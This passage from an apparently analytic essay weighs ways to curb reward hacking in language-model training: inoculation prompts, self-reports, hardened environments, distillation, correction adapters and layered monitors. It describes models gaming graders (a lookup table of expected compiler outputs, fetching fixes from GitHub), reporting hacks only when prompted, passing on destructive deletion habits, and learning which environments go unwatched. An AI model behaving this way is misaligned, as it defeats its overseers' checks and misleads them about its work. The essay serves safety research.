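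Kohonen concludes that developers should use inoculation only against the broader misbehaviour that hacking can cause, not against hacking itself. To reduce hacking, Kohonen would steer the model away from hacks while it attempts tasks. That seems right for a developer who mainly wants a model that programs well. If the main worry is sabotage, some lost learning may be acceptable, but no one has published a figure for how much a production run loses.

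One benefit of earlier hacking is that it exposes flawed environments sooner. A developer could give a disposable copy of the model permission to hack, train it briefly, and fix whatever flaws it exploits before the real run. Zarov and colleagues first noticed many kinds of flaw in their model's attempts rather than in code review, and concluded that "the policy is the most thorough auditor", where the policy is the model in training.

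### What it costs to check reports

Asking a model about its work takes more computing than reading activations it has already produced. The activation monitor that Jiang and colleagues built adds 8 milliseconds and needs no extra text, while the honesty question they compared it with requires another pass through the model. A confession takes even more computing, because the model has to write it and a judge has to score it. There don't seem to be published figures for how much computing this adds to a training run.

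Dismissing false reports would probably cost more than the computing. At the earlier example's error rate of 1 percent per attempt, with 50 attempts per environment, about 355 of 900 sound environments would produce at least one false report. A person would need about 59 hours to dismiss them at ten minutes each. Dearnaley's paired submissions would remove most of this work for hacks that a program can demonstrate, but not for flattery or misleading summaries, because someone still has to judge those reports.

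### Using disclosures to direct repairs

One good report can lead to many repairs, because environments often have the same flaw. In 60 of the environments that Zarov and colleagues fixed, the model could see some of the reference material in feedback, error messages or other data. A model's report of one of these leaks would have shown the developers what to look for in the other environments.

*IQuest-Q1* (2026), a report on a model for command-line work, describes a similar process based on detected hacks. The developers clean each environment beforehand, block suspicious actions while the model works, and audit the attempts afterwards. They exclude confirmed hacks from training and use them to improve the blocking rules.

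But a report usually describes only one way to cheat. In an audit for *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026), three leading models found hacks in 409 of 1,860 tasks, and some tasks had several different ones. After Zarov and colleagues removed the solutions from the version history in a set of software-repair tasks, agents in 24 of 66 sessions downloaded the original code or its fix from GitHub instead. Those sessions scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.05 for the others.

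A report of a hack is most useful when it leads developers to fix the underlying weakness. In one environment, agents had to write a compiler, and one agent instead stored the expected outputs in a table. The developers had already guarded against this by renaming variables and changing the spacing in the test programs. The agent's table ignored both changes, matched all 518 altered programs and scored 1,247, while the best honest score was 289. Changing the programs in deeper ways defeated that table, but the complete fix was to generate new test programs for every build.

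The attempt that the model reported should keep its reward, for the same reason that OpenAI scores confessions separately from answers.

### When one prompt asks for both hacks and reports

Inoculation and disclosure can interfere with each other. One suggestion is to have the inoculation prompt also tell the model to alert its supervisors whenever it uses an exploit, which should make hacks easy to find in training. But the developer removes the whole prompt before release, and the person who made the suggestion later noticed that the model could learn to report only when the prompt is present.

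The proposed remedy is to include the reporting instruction while the model makes its attempts and delete it before calculating the update. Wichers and colleagues' formula shows why this might work. Suppose the model reports 40 percent of its hacks without being asked and 90 percent when the prompt asks, and that 80 percent of any change carries over to ordinary use:

| How the developer uses the reporting instruction | Rate before training, under the update prompt | Rate that training pushes toward | Reporting in ordinary use afterwards |
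|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts and update, with no reward for reports | 90% | 50% | 8% |
| Attempts and update, with a reward for reports | 90% | 95% | 44% |
| Attempts only, with a reward for reports | 40% | 90% | 80% |

In the first row, the rate under the prompt falls by 40 points as the model drops reports that earn nothing, and 32 of those points carry over. In the last row, the prompt used for the update doesn't explain the reports, so training has to make the model more inclined to report on its own. The numbers are illustrative, since Wichers and colleagues fitted their formula to unwanted behaviour, not reporting.

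No published test of this combination exists, but a related experiment suggests the switch can change a model's habits. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, researchers generated answers with a prompt that encouraged hacking, removed every hack, and trained a model on the remaining answers without that prompt. The model hacked more afterwards, even though every answer it was trained on was correct.

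If a habit of hacking can carry over this way, a habit of reporting probably can too. But the experiment shows that the developer should delete only the reporting instruction and keep the permission to hack, because deleting both could teach the model to hack without permission.

Two kinds of permission can also interfere with each other. When Jose and Stastny gave inoculation prompts to the model they had trained on documents approving of hacking, the prompts still helped overall, but one prompt became unreliable. A spillway motivation may combine better with disclosure. Redwood Research expects that a model taught to see score-seeking as acceptable would be more willing to admit to it, which would help developers find flawed environments. The early spillway experiments didn't measure this.

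### Loose environments first, robust ones last

Since hardening every environment is expensive, a developer could train first on the environments that are easier to hack and finish with the most secure ones. The final stage would then discourage hacks the model learned earlier, and the developer could focus its most careful repairs on the smaller set of environments used in that stage.

The switch from loose to robust environments can come too late. If the model hacks on every attempt by then, all eight attempts in a group fail and there is no update. The developer has to switch while the model still makes some honest attempts, or add examples of honest work. The robust environments should also resemble the loose ones, because of conditional misalignment. A model trained with robust graders only in mathematics could stop cheating there but keep cheating when it writes software.

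No published experiment seems to have compared this order with its reverse, but *SimHack* (2026) tested the order of task difficulty. It introduced a simulator that predicts when hacking will start in a training run. It found that moving from easy tasks to hard ones made hacking worse, as did making more attempts at each task. Using the simulator to order tasks and identify risky ones delayed the start of hacking by 96.6 percent and improved the models' performance on the tasks.

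A developer who begins with loose environments should therefore not leave the hardest ones until the end of that stage. Collecting the data for the simulator took about 9,000 hours of processor time, which is a lot for a small laboratory but probably not for a company that trains leading models.

### Keeping the skills and discarding the hacker

Another proposal is to train a model in loose environments, then use it only as a teacher. The developer runs this teacher in robust environments, keeps the attempts without hacks, and trains a fresh copy of the base model to imitate them, which is a form of distillation. Imitation needs far fewer examples than reinforcement learning, so the developer can afford to check each one carefully. At $35 per thousand searches, checking 100,000 examples with one search each would cost $3,500.

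Training examples may pass on an unwanted habit even if they don't show it. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained a teacher model to delete files and accounts. They gave it harmless tasks such as listing directories, discarded every attempt that mentioned deletion, and trained student models on the rest. On ambiguous tasks, students built from the same base model as the teacher chose a destructive action first 35.5 percent of the time, compared with 1.2 percent for the original model. Students from a different model family also became more destructive on average.

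The results ranged from 8.8 to 59.8 percent across three training runs, and distillation in general accounted for some of the increase. But when the agents could investigate before acting, the students still ended 33.9 percent of episodes by irreversibly destroying something, compared with 6.4 percent for the original model. Dang and colleagues planted only one habit, and deleting files isn't reward hacking, so their figures don't show how much cheating would transfer.

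*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* is closer to the proposal, because its training examples were honest solutions from a model whose prompt encouraged hacking. In 32 percent of these examples, the reasoning still stated an intention to pass the tests. The model trained on them may have learned to hack partly from this reasoning, which a filter that checks only the final program would miss.

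The filter will also let some bad programs through. Rajan examined 873 attempts from the training data of an open coding agent that had passed their tests with code that differed from the reference solution. A model reviewer judged 6.9 percent of them wrong. Not all of these were deliberate hacks, but the rate is well above the 1.2 percent of hacked examples that was enough to start hacking in Khalifa and colleagues' experiment.

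*How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment* suggests adding an inoculation prompt during distillation, which might keep most of the teacher's skills while leaving out its bad habits. This is still a proposal. The paper also warns that complex habits need detailed prompts, so a developer would have to know quite a lot about how the teacher hacks.

### Correcting an attempt without hiding the problem

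Penalising hacks can make them harder to detect. To avoid this, a developer could leave the original behaviour alone and train the model to correct it. When a monitor flags an attempt, the developer asks the model to try again without the hack, then updates the model using only the second attempt and the monitor's score for it. A separate adapter, used only for corrections, would help keep this training from affecting the original behaviour.

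Suppose a model hacks in 5 percent of attempts, the monitor catches 60 percent of those hacks, and 90 percent of corrections work. The hack rate then falls from 5 to 2.3 percent of attempts, made up of the 2 percent that the monitor missed and the 0.3 percent where the correction failed. The monitor should still flag about 3 percent of first attempts, and a drop in that figure would indicate that the training had affected the original behaviour.

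The corrections take little extra work, since only flagged attempts need them. But they do nothing about hacks that the monitor misses, and they can't undo an action such as deleting someone's files, so the monitor has to intervene before the model acts. The developer also releases a model that still tends to hack. This might be acceptable where a monitor always runs, but not for a model whose weights anyone can download.

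A related idea is to have the model write two responses to each task, one to maximise its reward and one to do what the user meant. The ordinary grader scores the first, and a more careful judge can score the second. The person who proposed it gave it less than a 20 percent chance of working well enough to use in production. Neither idea appears to have been tested.

### Shared blind spots

The value of adding a second strategy depends on whether it finds the flaws that the first one missed. Suppose 100 of 1,000 environments are flawed and review catches 80 of them. The developer then adds disclosure, which would find 50 of the 100 if used alone:

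| How disclosure relates to review | Flaws it finds among the 80 caught | Flaws it finds among the 20 missed | Flawed environments left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each flaw is equally easy for it to find | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| It misses the same subtle flaws | 48 | 2 | 18 |

Disclosure has the same overall success rate in both rows, but it removes half of the remaining flaws in one case and only a tenth in the other. If it also adds 59 hours of work on false reports, finding each additional flaw takes about 6 hours in the first case and about 30 in the second. A developer should therefore measure how often a new layer finds flaws that the existing layers missed, for example by testing it on environments that passed review and were later found to have flaws.

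Review and disclosure could easily have the same weakness, since both may rely on similar language models. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-Bench Pro in which AI agents and software engineers reviewed the same 286 suspicious tasks, with five engineers on each task. The agent pipeline identified 200 broken tasks, and the engineers identified 249.

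The engineers and the agents disagreed most about tests that check too little and so let an incomplete program pass. The engineers named these as the main problem in 9.4 percent of the benchmark, and the agents did so in 4.1 percent. A model that misses this gap as an auditor may also miss it when asked to confess.

Better models can reduce this blind spot. Rajan's attacks exposed flaws in 22.4 percent of tasks with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and in 57.8 percent with the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5. But a stronger model in training can also find subtler hacks, so it isn't clear that the blind spot will disappear.

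Methods that change what a model learns may also protect against some hacks but not others. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) tested the method that sends updates from flagged hacks into removable parameters, using a monitor designed to miss some hacks. In an arithmetic environment, swapping which hacks the monitor could and couldn't detect left the trained model hacking about 60 percent of the time.

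Layers that use different evidence are less likely to fail together. Zarov and colleagues looked for large groups of attempts with exactly the same score. In one environment, 53 of 225 sessions ended with the score that a program gets by printing "error" for every input, so they could see that something was wrong without judging anyone's intentions. They also recommend checking that trivial programs, such as one that always gives the same answer, score about zero.

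Inoculation can work even if the developer hasn't found the flaw. If it prevented 80 percent of the broader harm from each remaining flawed environment, 18 of them would do about as much of that harm as 3.6 would without inoculation, although the model would still lose some skill. For hacks that nobody has found, the developer has to rely on a general prompt. If that prompt were half as effective, preventing only 40 percent of the broader harm, the 18 environments would do about as much as 11 would without inoculation.

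The layers could also be worth more than these counts suggest. In the discussion of *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, one participant compares detection to policing. If developers catch hacks reliably in most environments, investigate past cases and run sting operations, a model that can't tell which environments are safe to cheat in may not cheat anywhere. But reinforcement learning rewards hacks that succeed, so the model could also learn to recognise the environments where nobody catches it. Missing hacks in a tenth of environments would therefore be much worse if those environments shared an unusual feature than if they were a random tenth.

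### Choosing between them

The best choice depends on what the developer can check and how much a leftover hack would matter:

| Situation | Strategy to favour | Useful addition |
|---|---|---|
| A program can check the real result | Hardening | Strong checks where few attempts pass, and reports as leads |
| Nobody can check the result cheaply | Inoculation and disclosure | Careful grading on a small set of final tasks |
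| The monitor reliably recognises the hack | Repair, or a penalty if repair is impossible | A separate monitor outside the reward |
| The monitor misses many hacks | Inoculation, with the monitor kept out of the reward | Easier tasks, and reports that demonstrate the hack |
| A leftover hack would only waste training | Repairs to the environments that waste the most | Occasional audits of the rest |
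| A leftover hack could teach sabotage | Withdrawing doubtful environments | Every other layer, and saved checkpoints |

Ordinary programming tasks mostly belong in the first row. The developer can run the code, generate new tests and compare the result with a reference solution, so most of the budget should go to hardening. Inoculation is a reasonable backup for the flaws that remain, if the developer accepts that hacking may start sooner.

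Research advice and long reports are harder to grade. A developer may not be able to tell whether an answer is good, let alone whether the model cheated, and the expensive grader may make mistakes too. Disclosure is more attractive here because the model may be able to report a weakness that no reviewer would find in a reasonable time. A spillway motivation could also help. But the evidence for both is weakest on this kind of task, so a developer shouldn't rely on them where a mistake would be dangerous.

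When a leftover hack could do serious harm, it may be better to withdraw an environment than to find out whether it is flawed. In the earlier example of a monitor that flagged 90 flawed environments and 90 sound ones, reviewers wrongly returned 18 of the flawed ones to training. Withdrawing all 180 would avoid those mistakes and take almost no staff time, but it would also remove a tenth of the sound environments. The ten flawed environments that the monitor missed would remain, and the developer would need other evidence to find them.
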